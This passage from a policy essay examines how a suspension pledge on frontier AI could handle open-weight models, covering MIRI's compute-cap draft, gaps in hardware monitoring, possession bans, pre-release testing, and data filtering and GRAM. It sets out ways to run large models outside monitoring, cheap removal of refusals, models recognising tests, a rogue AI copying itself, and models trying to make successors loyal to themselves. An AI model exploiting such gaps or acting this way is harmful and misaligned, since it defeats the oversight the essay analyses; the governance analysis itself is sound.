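Governments could instead require anyone with more than a certain amount of hardware to keep it where inspectors can see it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, published a detailed plan for such a limit in November 2025. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limit worldwide.

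The draft bans any new training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no approval. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s has to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few individuals.

The training and hardware limits support each other. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model in secret, but a large one would take years.

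### What the draft allows owners of released weights to do

People may go on running the models they already have. The commentary on Article IV counts 50 to 100 models trained above 10^24 operations by mid-2025, many of them open-weight, and says it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them". The draft limits how far people can improve them instead. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, which has a lower limit of 10^23 operations. For Kimi K3, which uses about 104 billion parameters for each token:

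tokens allowed = 10^23 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 160 billion

The duty to report begins at a tenth of that, about 16 billion tokens. Someone who wants to remove the model's refusals might need only 10 million, so under the draft they could do it without reporting it.

This leniency is deliberate, because the draft is meant to prevent the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to control its use, by more invasive means. They thought the models of August 2025 didn't obviously need this. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out later, and the signatories to a suspension pledge would be acting because they considered some model too dangerous to keep running.

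Parts of the draft would still help them. Under Article VII, inspectors at monitored sites can require operators to declare what their chips are doing, rerun samples of the work to check, and use remote deactivation where the hardware allows it. If the inspectors can't verify the chips' activity, the operator has to power the chips off. Governments could add a rule against running a covered model during a suspension. If China joined, the rule would bind Tencent and other Chinese hosts that might refuse to sign a private pledge.

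An appendix also recommends that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models that could help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, but it doesn't specify what the standards should require.

### Which models fit under the limit

The largest cluster of H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored has 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1.28 terabytes in total. Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it doesn't fit. gpt-oss-120b fits on one H100, so the same cluster could run 16 copies.

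The margin for Kimi K3 is small. At 3 bits per parameter:

2.8 trillion × 3 ÷ 8 = 1.05 terabytes

That fits, leaving about 230 gigabytes for conversations. The conversion would reduce the model's quality by an amount that depends on the method, but anyone skilled enough to run such a cluster could probably do it.

Other hardware offers more memory for the same computing power. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 by the draft's measure but has 141 gigabytes of memory. Apple's desktop computers are an extreme case. A Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes has as much memory as six H100s but only a small fraction of one H100's computing power. The next table uses a generous guess of 150 trillion operations a second for each Mac Studio, compared with 989 trillion for an H100.

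| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Memory | Holds Kimi K3 at 4 bits? | Over the computing limit? | Over a 1.28 TB memory limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 1 | 0.08 TB | No | No | No |
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1.28 TB | No | No | No |
| 16 H200s | 16 | 2.26 TB | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 Mac Studios | About 0.6 | 2.05 TB | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 B300s | About 18 | 2.30 TB | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the limit covered only computing power, one person could own about 105 of these Mac Studios, enough for 26 copies of Kimi K3. The definition in Article II prevents this by covering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or "accelerator memory". Article V and the appendix on finding chips describe the limit only as computing capacity, so anyone who copied the rule from there would leave out the memory limit.

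Even with the fuller definition, the draft doesn't specify whether the memory shared by a Mac's processor and graphics chip counts as accelerator memory. An ordinary server with two terabytes of standard memory and no AI chips probably falls outside the definition, but it can run Kimi K3 slowly. A rule meant to stop people from running large models should count all memory that could hold a model's weights.

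### How fast a high-memory desktop can run a large model

Running a model for one person takes very little computing power. Each token requires about two operations per active parameter, or 2.1 × 10^11 operations for Kimi K3. The machine also has to read all the active parameters from memory, which is 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The 2025 Mac Studio with Apple's M3 Ultra chip reads 819 gigabytes a second, so:

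fastest possible speed = 819 ÷ 52 ≈ 16 tokens a second

At that speed the model uses about 3.3 trillion operations a second, a third of one percent of what an H100 can do, so computing power is hardly a constraint. In a simple setup, four machines are no faster than one for a single user, because each holds a quarter of the model's layers and waits for the others to finish. More elaborate setups split the work within each layer, but the machines then spend more time exchanging data.

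Actual speeds are lower than this ceiling but still useful. A 1,000-token answer would take at least a minute, and a million tokens of agent work would take at least 17 hours. This roughly agrees with the four hours Kimi K3 took to build a web application on four Mac Studios.

A limit on computing power restricts how many people one cluster can serve. It would therefore help with a general slowdown or against thousands of agents running at once, but it would not stop one patient person from asking a few dangerous questions.

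People could also split a model between several homes. Passing a token from one group of layers to the next takes only tens of kilobytes, which an ordinary internet connection can handle. Petals, a free program from 2022, runs large models this way on volunteers' computers. The draft covers machines that are "networked to perform workloads together", so such a group would break the rules if its combined hardware exceeded the limit. Inspectors would have trouble finding the group because its traffic would look much like other encrypted traffic.

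### Why the limit can't go much lower

In an emergency, the draft lets the head of its technical body change the cluster limit immediately for 30 days. The limit would have to fall below one H100 to cover gpt-oss-120b, and below about a seventh of an H100 to cover a Mac Studio.

The authorities couldn't enforce that. Article V gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. By the appendix's estimates, they would register clusters of 10,000 H100s on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 would take until the second year. For a single H100, the entry is "Never", and the table lists no method for finding one. Satellites can spot a large data centre's cooling equipment and power lines, but one H100 draws only 700 watts, less than a kettle.

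Sales records would reveal many of the owners, but not those who bought smuggled chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Most advanced AI chips have at least 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for a copy of gpt-oss-120b.

The limit would also need to fall over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability drops to a third each year. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three to give the same protection. The draft therefore also bans research that makes training more efficient. The ban would slow the arrival of better small models, but anything released before it took effect would stay in circulation.

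### Banning possession

A law could make keeping the files an offence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that governments prohibit the "possession and use" of any AI system trained with more than 10^24 operations, as well as its development. MIRI's draft has the same threshold but applies it only to new training.

Many ordinary users would be breaking such a law. Scher and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b's training at about 5 × 10^24 operations, so every office with a copy would have to delete it. Some laptops would hold illegal models too. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the threshold corresponds to:

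10^24 ÷ (6 × 2.7 × 10^10) ≈ 6 trillion training tokens

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Miotti allows for regular reviews of the threshold, but a threshold high enough to exempt laptop users would also exempt some models that worry the signatories.

The treaty provides no way to find the files. Its monitoring covers large concentrations of hardware, and its example of how to stop a dangerous model from spreading is withdrawing access to the developer's service. gpt-oss-120b fits on a cheap memory stick and Kimi K3 on a portable drive, and once the owner encrypts the files, they look like random data.

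Police could scan people's computers for banned models, but this would seriously invade privacy. Suppose a country has 100 million computers, of which 100,000 hold a banned model, and the scanner finds 90% of those but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 90,000 offenders and almost 100,000 innocent people. It would also need access to everyone's files, and a later government or a hacker could use that access for something else.

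Scher and colleagues favour inspectors in data centres and interviews with AI researchers, but not monitoring of consumer computers. They doubt that such monitoring would be possible and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable".

Narrower bans are more likely to work. In February 2025 the British government proposed making it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children. Police can look for such tools when they search a suspect's devices for the images, and the tools have no lawful use. General-purpose models, by contrast, have many lawful uses, and police have no other reason to search most of their owners' devices.

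A bill that US Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have gone further by banning imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics warned that downloading a DeepSeek model could then bring up to 20 years in prison. Congress didn't pass the bill. The threat of such a sentence would persuade most companies to delete their copies, but it would also make people afraid to report an accident or a dangerous flaw.

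Banks, hospitals and universities would probably obey a ban on possession, but criminals would mostly ignore it. In the earlier displacement example, attackers accounted for 90% of the original risk, so a ban that stopped all ordinary users but no attackers from switching would lower s only from 0.84 to 0.81. A ban would also remove the copies that hospitals and security teams might need as a fallback.

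A government that wanted to support a suspension could achieve most of the compliance possible with a more modest rule. It could forbid organisations to run a covered model or sell access to it during the suspension, with an exemption for essential services. It could check compliance through company records and data-centre inspections. Individuals could keep their files, and the police would have no reason to search homes.

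### A model that spreads by itself

These measures all depend on each copy having an owner who can be ordered to stop. If a rogue AI copied itself onto computers around the world, those copies might have no such owner. In a paper for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three extreme responses: disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI tools to counter the rogue system.

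According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of the three options was reliable, and each brought great uncertainty and a risk of catastrophic collateral damage. The RAND paper is a preliminary study of a few options, so better ones may exist. Until somebody finds one, the signatories can't count on an emergency measure to remove copies their pledge didn't reach.

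## Asking open-weight developers to commit before release

The developer of an open-weight model controls every copy of it until publication. Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists four sites that offered the weights for download that day and seven companies that were already selling access. If Meta had found a dangerous flaw on 14 October, it could have cancelled the release. By 16 October, it would have needed help from the four sites, the seven companies and everyone who had downloaded a copy to withdraw the model.

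Releasing a model's weights also weakens the evidence from safety tests, because a test covers one version of the model and other people will make new ones. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite earlier work that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. A useful pledge therefore has to take effect before release and account for the changes others will make afterwards.

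### Promises a developer could make

| Promise | Trigger | Who checks | Effect on copies already out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Any new model above an agreed size or benchmark score | An independent evaluator with access to the weights | None, but the same tests can show which published models share a danger |
| Offer hosted access first | A new model that beats every published one on a test of the danger | Anyone, by comparing dates | None |
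| Withhold weights above a threshold | A score on that test, after the testers have fine-tuned the model | An independent evaluator | None, and little benefit if a published model is already above the threshold |
| Publish nothing new during a suspension | The suspension notice | Anyone, by watching the download sites | None, but the developer adds no stronger ones |

The tests should measure how dangerous someone could make the model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to see how dangerous it could become. Zhang reports that OpenAI concluded the release could add new biological capabilities, although DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models did about as well on the same test. OpenAI released the model because even the fine-tuned version stayed below the "High" risk level in its safety framework. Such testing was unusual. A month earlier, *The Safety Gap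 Toolkit* (2025) had found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models, with or without safeguards.

A good test result is still weak evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise tests, so the tests can miss a dangerous ability. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe." The threshold for withholding weights should therefore be well below the level the signatories fear.

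Toh and Jain would rather have an independent body check models than leave it to developers or regulators. Developers can judge their own models quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators have authority but move slowly and set crude thresholds. In July 2026, Anthropic argued for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, in every country. It thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons made with AI would threaten China too.

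If a new model is good at finding software flaws, a period of hosted access lets companies find and fix their own flaws before attackers get a copy that nobody monitors. Ninety days would match the deadline that security researchers commonly give companies to fix a flaw before publishing it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights before the end of the month, so its hosted period lasted about two weeks at most. A hosted period without incidents is weak evidence that releasing the weights is safe, because a patient attacker has good reason to wait for them.

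Governments regard withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards but, as Zhang notes, have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. A common approach is to assess marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what is already available. This makes sense for a single release but fails over a series. Suppose the danger level on some test is 60 and the best published model scores 50. Five developers could each release a model 2 points better than the last and honestly say that it added little, but the fifth model would reach 60. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it has to bind several developers because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

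The promise to publish nothing new is the easiest to check, but it should explicitly cover upgraded versions of existing models, since Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training. It could exempt a repaired version if the evaluator confirms that the repair adds no capability. It should also apply from the day a developer signs and require the developer to give the other signatories 30 days' notice of any large release. Otherwise, a developer that expected a suspension could publish its unreleased models the day before it began.

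### Who still publishes their best model

| Developer | Open-weight model | Apparently its best? | Published policy on releasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | None by the end of 2025 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Yes, when released | None by the end of 2025 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Yes | None by the end of 2025, though it signed the Seoul commitments |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | No | None by the end of 2025 |
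| Mistral | Large 4 | Yes | In mid-2025, only a system for filtering users' requests |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | No | Risk thresholds that apply to every kind of release |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | No | Risk thresholds, with tests of a fine-tuned version |
| Amazon | Ergo | Unclear | No deployment above critical thresholds without safeguards |

The three Chinese companies that publish their best models have good commercial reasons to continue. Customers who won't send data to a Chinese server can run the weights themselves or use an American host, and foreign hosts supply chips that the developers find hard to buy. Moonshot can also charge large hosts under Kimi K3's licence. These companies would lose much of their foreign market if they promised to stop publishing. Alibaba has less at stake. It has a cloud business, publishes many smaller models, and launched Qwen3-Max in September 2025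 only as a service.

Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* that customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider. Amazon also rents out the chips that such models run on, and it designed Ergo together with one of its own chips. If closed developers suspended their services, Amazon's customers would want models like Ergo even more, so a promise to hold back the next version would cost Amazon most during a suspension.

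Meta has been inconsistent about publishing its models' weights. It published its Llama models but kept the first Muse Spark models closed. In August 2026 it promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Fortune (2026) links the promise to competition with DeepSeek and Moonshot. Three weeks later Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish that model's weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In October it released Muse Spark Open, which it acknowledged was less capable than Muse Wonder, a model it had launched three days earlier (AiSeek, *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context*, 2026).

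Customers had used Muse Spark 1.2 for at least nine weeks when the open version appeared, so Meta's commercial timing created something close to a hosted period. A pledge that required this delay would probably meet less resistance at Meta than one that barred open release altogether. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, treats wide access as a matter of principle. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls a balance of power the foundation of safety and sees great danger in leaving the strongest AI to a few institutions.

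Competition also discourages restraint, because a developer that waits 90 days may lose its place to a competitor. Meta presented Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model. Less than seven weeks later, Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo had completed 65.4% of the tasks on Amazon's private coding test and Muse Spark Open 28.1%. Amazon designed the test and had an interest in the result, but Ergo also led by a wide margin on public tests.

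### What Meta's policy promises

Meta's policy is a useful example for drafters because the company publishes weights and has a detailed safety framework. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds based on how much a model would contribute to specific catastrophic scenarios. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, the framework prescribes measures to restrict it. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* applies the same standards to open, hosted and closed models.

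Equal standards are fair only if the tests for a published model leave out every safeguard that a user can remove, such as a filter on Meta's servers. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because anyone could download the weights, and said the model met the thresholds for release. But it promised only that the full evaluation report would follow "soon" after the release, so people could download the weights before they could read the complete evidence. Özcan and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2025, when Meta released its strongest open-weight models without a public assessment against its own framework. A pledge could require the developer to give the report to an independent evaluator at least 30 days before releasing the model.

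### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Some developers hope to make weights safe enough to publish. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a little further training can undo the refusals. Tamper-resistant training tries to make them last, for example by training the model against simulated attempts to remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods have consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training, and often sooner.

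O'Brien and colleagues tried keeping the knowledge out from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. A program searched the training documents for terms that often appear in text about dangerous biology and flagged about 8% of the main collection. The strictest filter deleted everything flagged. In a less strict version, a small language model reread some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

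The researchers tested the models on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. On questions without answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge didn't suffer. The team then trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, across 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with protections added after training. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't weaken the filtered models' resistance, though it quickly undid one of the added protections.

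That attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. A well-funded group could spend thousands of times more, so the experiment shows that the models resist an amateur but gives little evidence that they would resist a government laboratory. The models were also small and, by 2026 standards, weak. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the other biology it has learned.

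Filtered models can also still use information that a person supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models often answered correctly. An added protection blocked this in ordinary use, but no combination of defences survived the hardest test. The researchers note that a person who can find such a passage may not need the model much. That is less reassuring when the hard part of a task is combining many public sources.

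*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint research agenda, lists filtering training data as a promising approach and recommends that developers test models under malicious fine-tuning. Filtering is more practical for preventing biological misuse than hacking, because a developer can remove virology papers and still sell a good coding model. Repairing software and breaking into it require such similar skills that a filter strict enough to prevent hacking would probably ruin the coding model.

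### Keeping hazardous knowledge in a part that can be removed

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer that also wants an unfiltered version for vaccine researchers has to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a study from AE Studio and Anthropic, tested a cheaper method called GRAM.

GRAM adds a small module of extra weights to each layer of the model for every hazardous field, such as virology. Training on ordinary text updates the model's shared weights as usual. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module, but updates the shared weights on only some of the batches. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved customers.

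The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four removable fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The researchers scored each model by comparing it with an ordinary one trained on everything:

compute ratio = training after which the ordinary model predicts a text equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training

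A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the ordinary one in that field. After the researchers deleted a module, the ratio for its field fell about as far as with filtering, while the ratio for general performance stayed close to 1. When half of the training documents had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering, lowering the ratio for deleted fields to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. This was because unlabelled virology papers still trained mainly the virology module.

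A ratio of 0.60 means that the reduced model was as good at predicting text in the deleted field as the ordinary model was after 60% of its training. Much of this ability is general skill with language, which any model needs, so the ratio doesn't mean that 60% of the virology remained. The study didn't test whether the models could answer practical questions or carry out tasks.

The researchers also retrained the reduced models on about half a million tokens from the deleted field. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, and much better than an "unlearning" method that tries to erase knowledge after training. But O'Brien's hardest attack used roughly 600 times as much text, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery if somebody uses substantially more than they did. The protection grew stronger with model size across seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.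 Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest of these, so it's too early to assume that the trend continues.

Developers of existing models might prefer a method that doesn't require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes adding new expert blocks to a trained mixture-of-experts model, the design that Kimi K3 uses, and moving hazardous knowledge into them. The developer then removes those blocks and cleans up the hazardous knowledge that remains in the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes safeguards for open-weight models as immature, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that no Claude model uses GRAM and that possibly none ever will.

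### Why a safer model still can't be switched off

The "off switch" in Anthropic's title removes one kind of knowledge, such as virology, from a model and leaves the rest working. The developer has to use it before publishing the model. If evaluators later find that the published model writes insecure login pages or deceives its users, having removed the virology module doesn't help, and the developer still can't stop the copies.

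Filtering can make a suspension more effective, though, by lowering h, the risk of each unit of use that moves to a remaining model. Suppose signatories suspend their models because of a biological danger, 80% of use moves to filtered open-weight models, and h is 0.2. The pledge then removes 84% of the original risk (1 − 0.8 × 0.2). Filtering helps in this way with accidents and with users who take whatever model their host offers. A deliberate attacker can choose any model ever published and will pick an unfiltered one, so for attackers h depends on the most useful old model still in circulation.

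### Whether the existing stock would fade

One hopeful argument is that if developers stop releasing new models, the published ones will gradually become obsolete, and nobody will need to find and delete them.

Users leave old models when something better appears, as GLM-5.2's rapid growth in June 2026 showed, but a model that does its job well enough can stay in use for years. The search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 dates from 2021 and is still heavily downloaded. During a suspension, the closed models that would normally draw users away are offline, so the published models become more important, and their use can begin to decline only when the suspension ends.

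A model can also remain dangerous after it becomes unpopular. An old model becomes less useful for hacking as defenders repair the flaws it can find. Its biological knowledge stays useful for much longer, because a pathogen that was dangerous in 2026 will still be dangerous in 2030. Anthropic fears that attackers could use capable models to weaponise viruses quickly, while defences against them would take years to build even in the best case.

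Companies can also improve models that have already been released, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Few companies can afford that much retraining, and a pledge could include most of those that can. Smaller groups would still fine-tune and merge models and give them better tools.

A halt to new releases therefore protects the signatories' existing lead more than it reduces the danger from published models. With an 8-point gap, open-weight models would otherwise match the suspended ones in about seven or eight months. If every major open-weight developer kept its promise, catching up would depend on how far other people could improve the existing weights, and would probably take considerably longer. A single strong developer outside the agreement could undo most of this delay. Amazon's comparison of open-weight models includes one from Nvidia, which isn't among the eight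 developers in the table above.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging precedent for limiting new supply while leaving existing products alone. It restricted the production and trade of gases that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs for most purposes by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, but owners could keep their old refrigerators. The ozone layer is slowly recovering as a result.

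Parts of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting gases, would suit open-weight models. Relatively few companies made the gases, just as few train large models today. A fund paid for developing countries to switch to other chemicals, and a pledge could similarly compensate developers that hold back a release. Countries in the treaty restricted trade with those outside it, and hosts that sign a pledge could refuse to serve any model that a developer published during a suspension. The treaty also allowed limited production for essential uses such as asthma inhalers, and a pledge could exempt repaired models.

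The comparison fails on what happens to the stock. Gas leaks out of old equipment. If 5% of it escapes each year:

gas left after 14 years = starting amount × 0.95^14 ≈ half

Scientists estimated in 2020 that CFCs still in old equipment could leak and delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. But each tonne can escape only once, so the size of the stock limits the total damage. Running a model doesn't use up its weights, so waiting won't eliminate the stock of weights. One surviving file can be copied a million times at almost no cost, and its owner can make each copy better than the original.

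Violations of the treaty are also easier to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that the banned gas CFC-11 was declining more slowly in the atmosphere than expected, which they could tell from air samples without inspecting any factories. They later traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions dropped sharply after the discovery. If a developer secretly gave new weights to a few customers during a suspension, the signatories would have no comparable way to detect it.

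## Deciding whether to sign a pledge that leaves open-weight models out

Companies weighing a suspension pledge can draw on a public dispute that began in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and amid reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of companies organised by Microsoft responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. Anthropic didn't sign. On 27 July, Amodei replied with a statement that opposed a ban but disputed some of the letter's claims. Pacing the Frontier followed a day later. In it, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated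 AI development. Anthropic endorsed that letter as a company, according to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Nearly everyone in the dispute was talking about training or releasing new models. Applying their arguments to products that customers already use is an inference, and it strengthens some arguments and weakens others.

### Whether use and leadership would pass to others

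US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports this and a similar remark by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Leavy (2026) expresses the same view in the headline *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

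The argument fits a suspension better than the training pause Johnson had in mind, because a company that switches off its product starts losing customers at once, and good substitutes are on sale. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic annualised revenue of more than $65 billion. They also report that Fireworks, an American host, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models even without a suspension.

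A suspension could also cut off the customer revenue that closed developers use to fund their next models and their safety research. If that happens, they could lose their lead to companies that never signed the pledge.

The best objection is that trailing developers depend on the leading ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that if American companies trained models more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. *America First* calls it plausible that slowing American developers would also slow open models elsewhere, though it relies on one researcher's rough estimate of where those models' progress comes from. A suspension would immediately stop the supply of new answers to copy, sooner than a training pause could, but it would do nothing about stolen algorithms.

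A critic who thinks the pledge is futile can reply that distillation explains only part of open-weight progress, so open-weight developers would progress more slowly but have more customers than before. That reply is hard to answer if the suspension lasts a year, but it has much less force over two weeks, when most software would not yet have switched to open-weight models. Even a company that lost a month's sales would still have its chips, staff and unreleased models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long?

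Amodei's answer on China, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He backs three bills to that end, including the Chip Security Act. These bills restrict chips, so they would not remove the copies of Kimi K3 already on other people's machines.

### Whether acting on the strongest models is enough

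Amodei is also the clearest advocate of acting on the strongest models first. In an August exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". Responding to the charge that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them, he argued that this approach would put the leading companies at a disadvantage and help their challengers, including open-weight developers.

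In his September essay, Amodei explains why the strongest models come first. He takes the July attack on Hugging Face as a warning. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than the one behind that attack, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If only the best closed models could do this at first, switching them off would remove the danger for a time, even if other models kept running.

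He also argues that time has become more useful. He thinks slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can see in today's models how alignment goes wrong in practice. A suspension would preserve this benefit because the developer's researchers could keep studying a model that customers can't use.

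The AI Futures Project comes closer to proposing a suspension. It says that if a company catches its models doing something plainly misaligned, such as trying to make the next model loyal to themselves, slowing down would probably help, but the company really needs to "un-deploy the misaligned model" until good protections exist. Its example involves models used inside an AI company. The same reasoning applies to a model sold as a product, though withdrawing it would cost the company more in lost sales.

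A pledge that leaves open-weight models out gives their developers time to catch up. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but open-weight developers would probably match the suspended models in seven months to a year and a half, depending on the gap at the start. The same dangerous ability would then be in circulation with no one monitoring its use.

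Amodei replies that the exemption should shrink as open-weight models catch up to the frontier. In the exchange with Baker, he supports the approach the Trump administration was reportedly taking, which was to test open-weight models as they got closer. A pledge could do the same by leaving open-weight models out only while they stay below the dangerous level. But a bad test result wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights unless the developer or its government agreed to withhold them.

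### Whether the pledge should be a step towards an international agreement

Some of Amodei's critics therefore think that a domestic slowdown is worth little unless it leads to a deal with China. Lifland (2026) sets out this position for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. One of his two model agreements is the draft by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would resume the work as slowly as the United States could without losing.

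People inside the companies want an agreement too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to take up the subject in their September talks. Those talks produced at least one small result, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay.

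The terms of a deal are harder to settle. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling, and to drop that threat in exchange for pacing on both sides. They had already argued for collaboration in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), after DeepSeek released R1. By contrast, Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 describes the main task for America and its allies as not squandering their advantage.

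For Lifland's purpose, a suspension has the advantage over a training pause that anyone can check whether an American company's product is still available. Nobody in Beijing can see whether the company has stopped a training run. The lost revenue would also make the suspension harder to dismiss as publicity.

Chinese commentators have found several reasons to dismiss the September essay, some of which appear in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, called the proposal a way to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that audits and safety tests would slow later entrants more than the leaders, who can afford them. Liang Huaixin, who studies national security, saw a wish to preserve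 American dominance. The article adds that Amodei published the essay a day after news of Anthropic's plans to go public, and that the company was buying enormous amounts of computing capacity.

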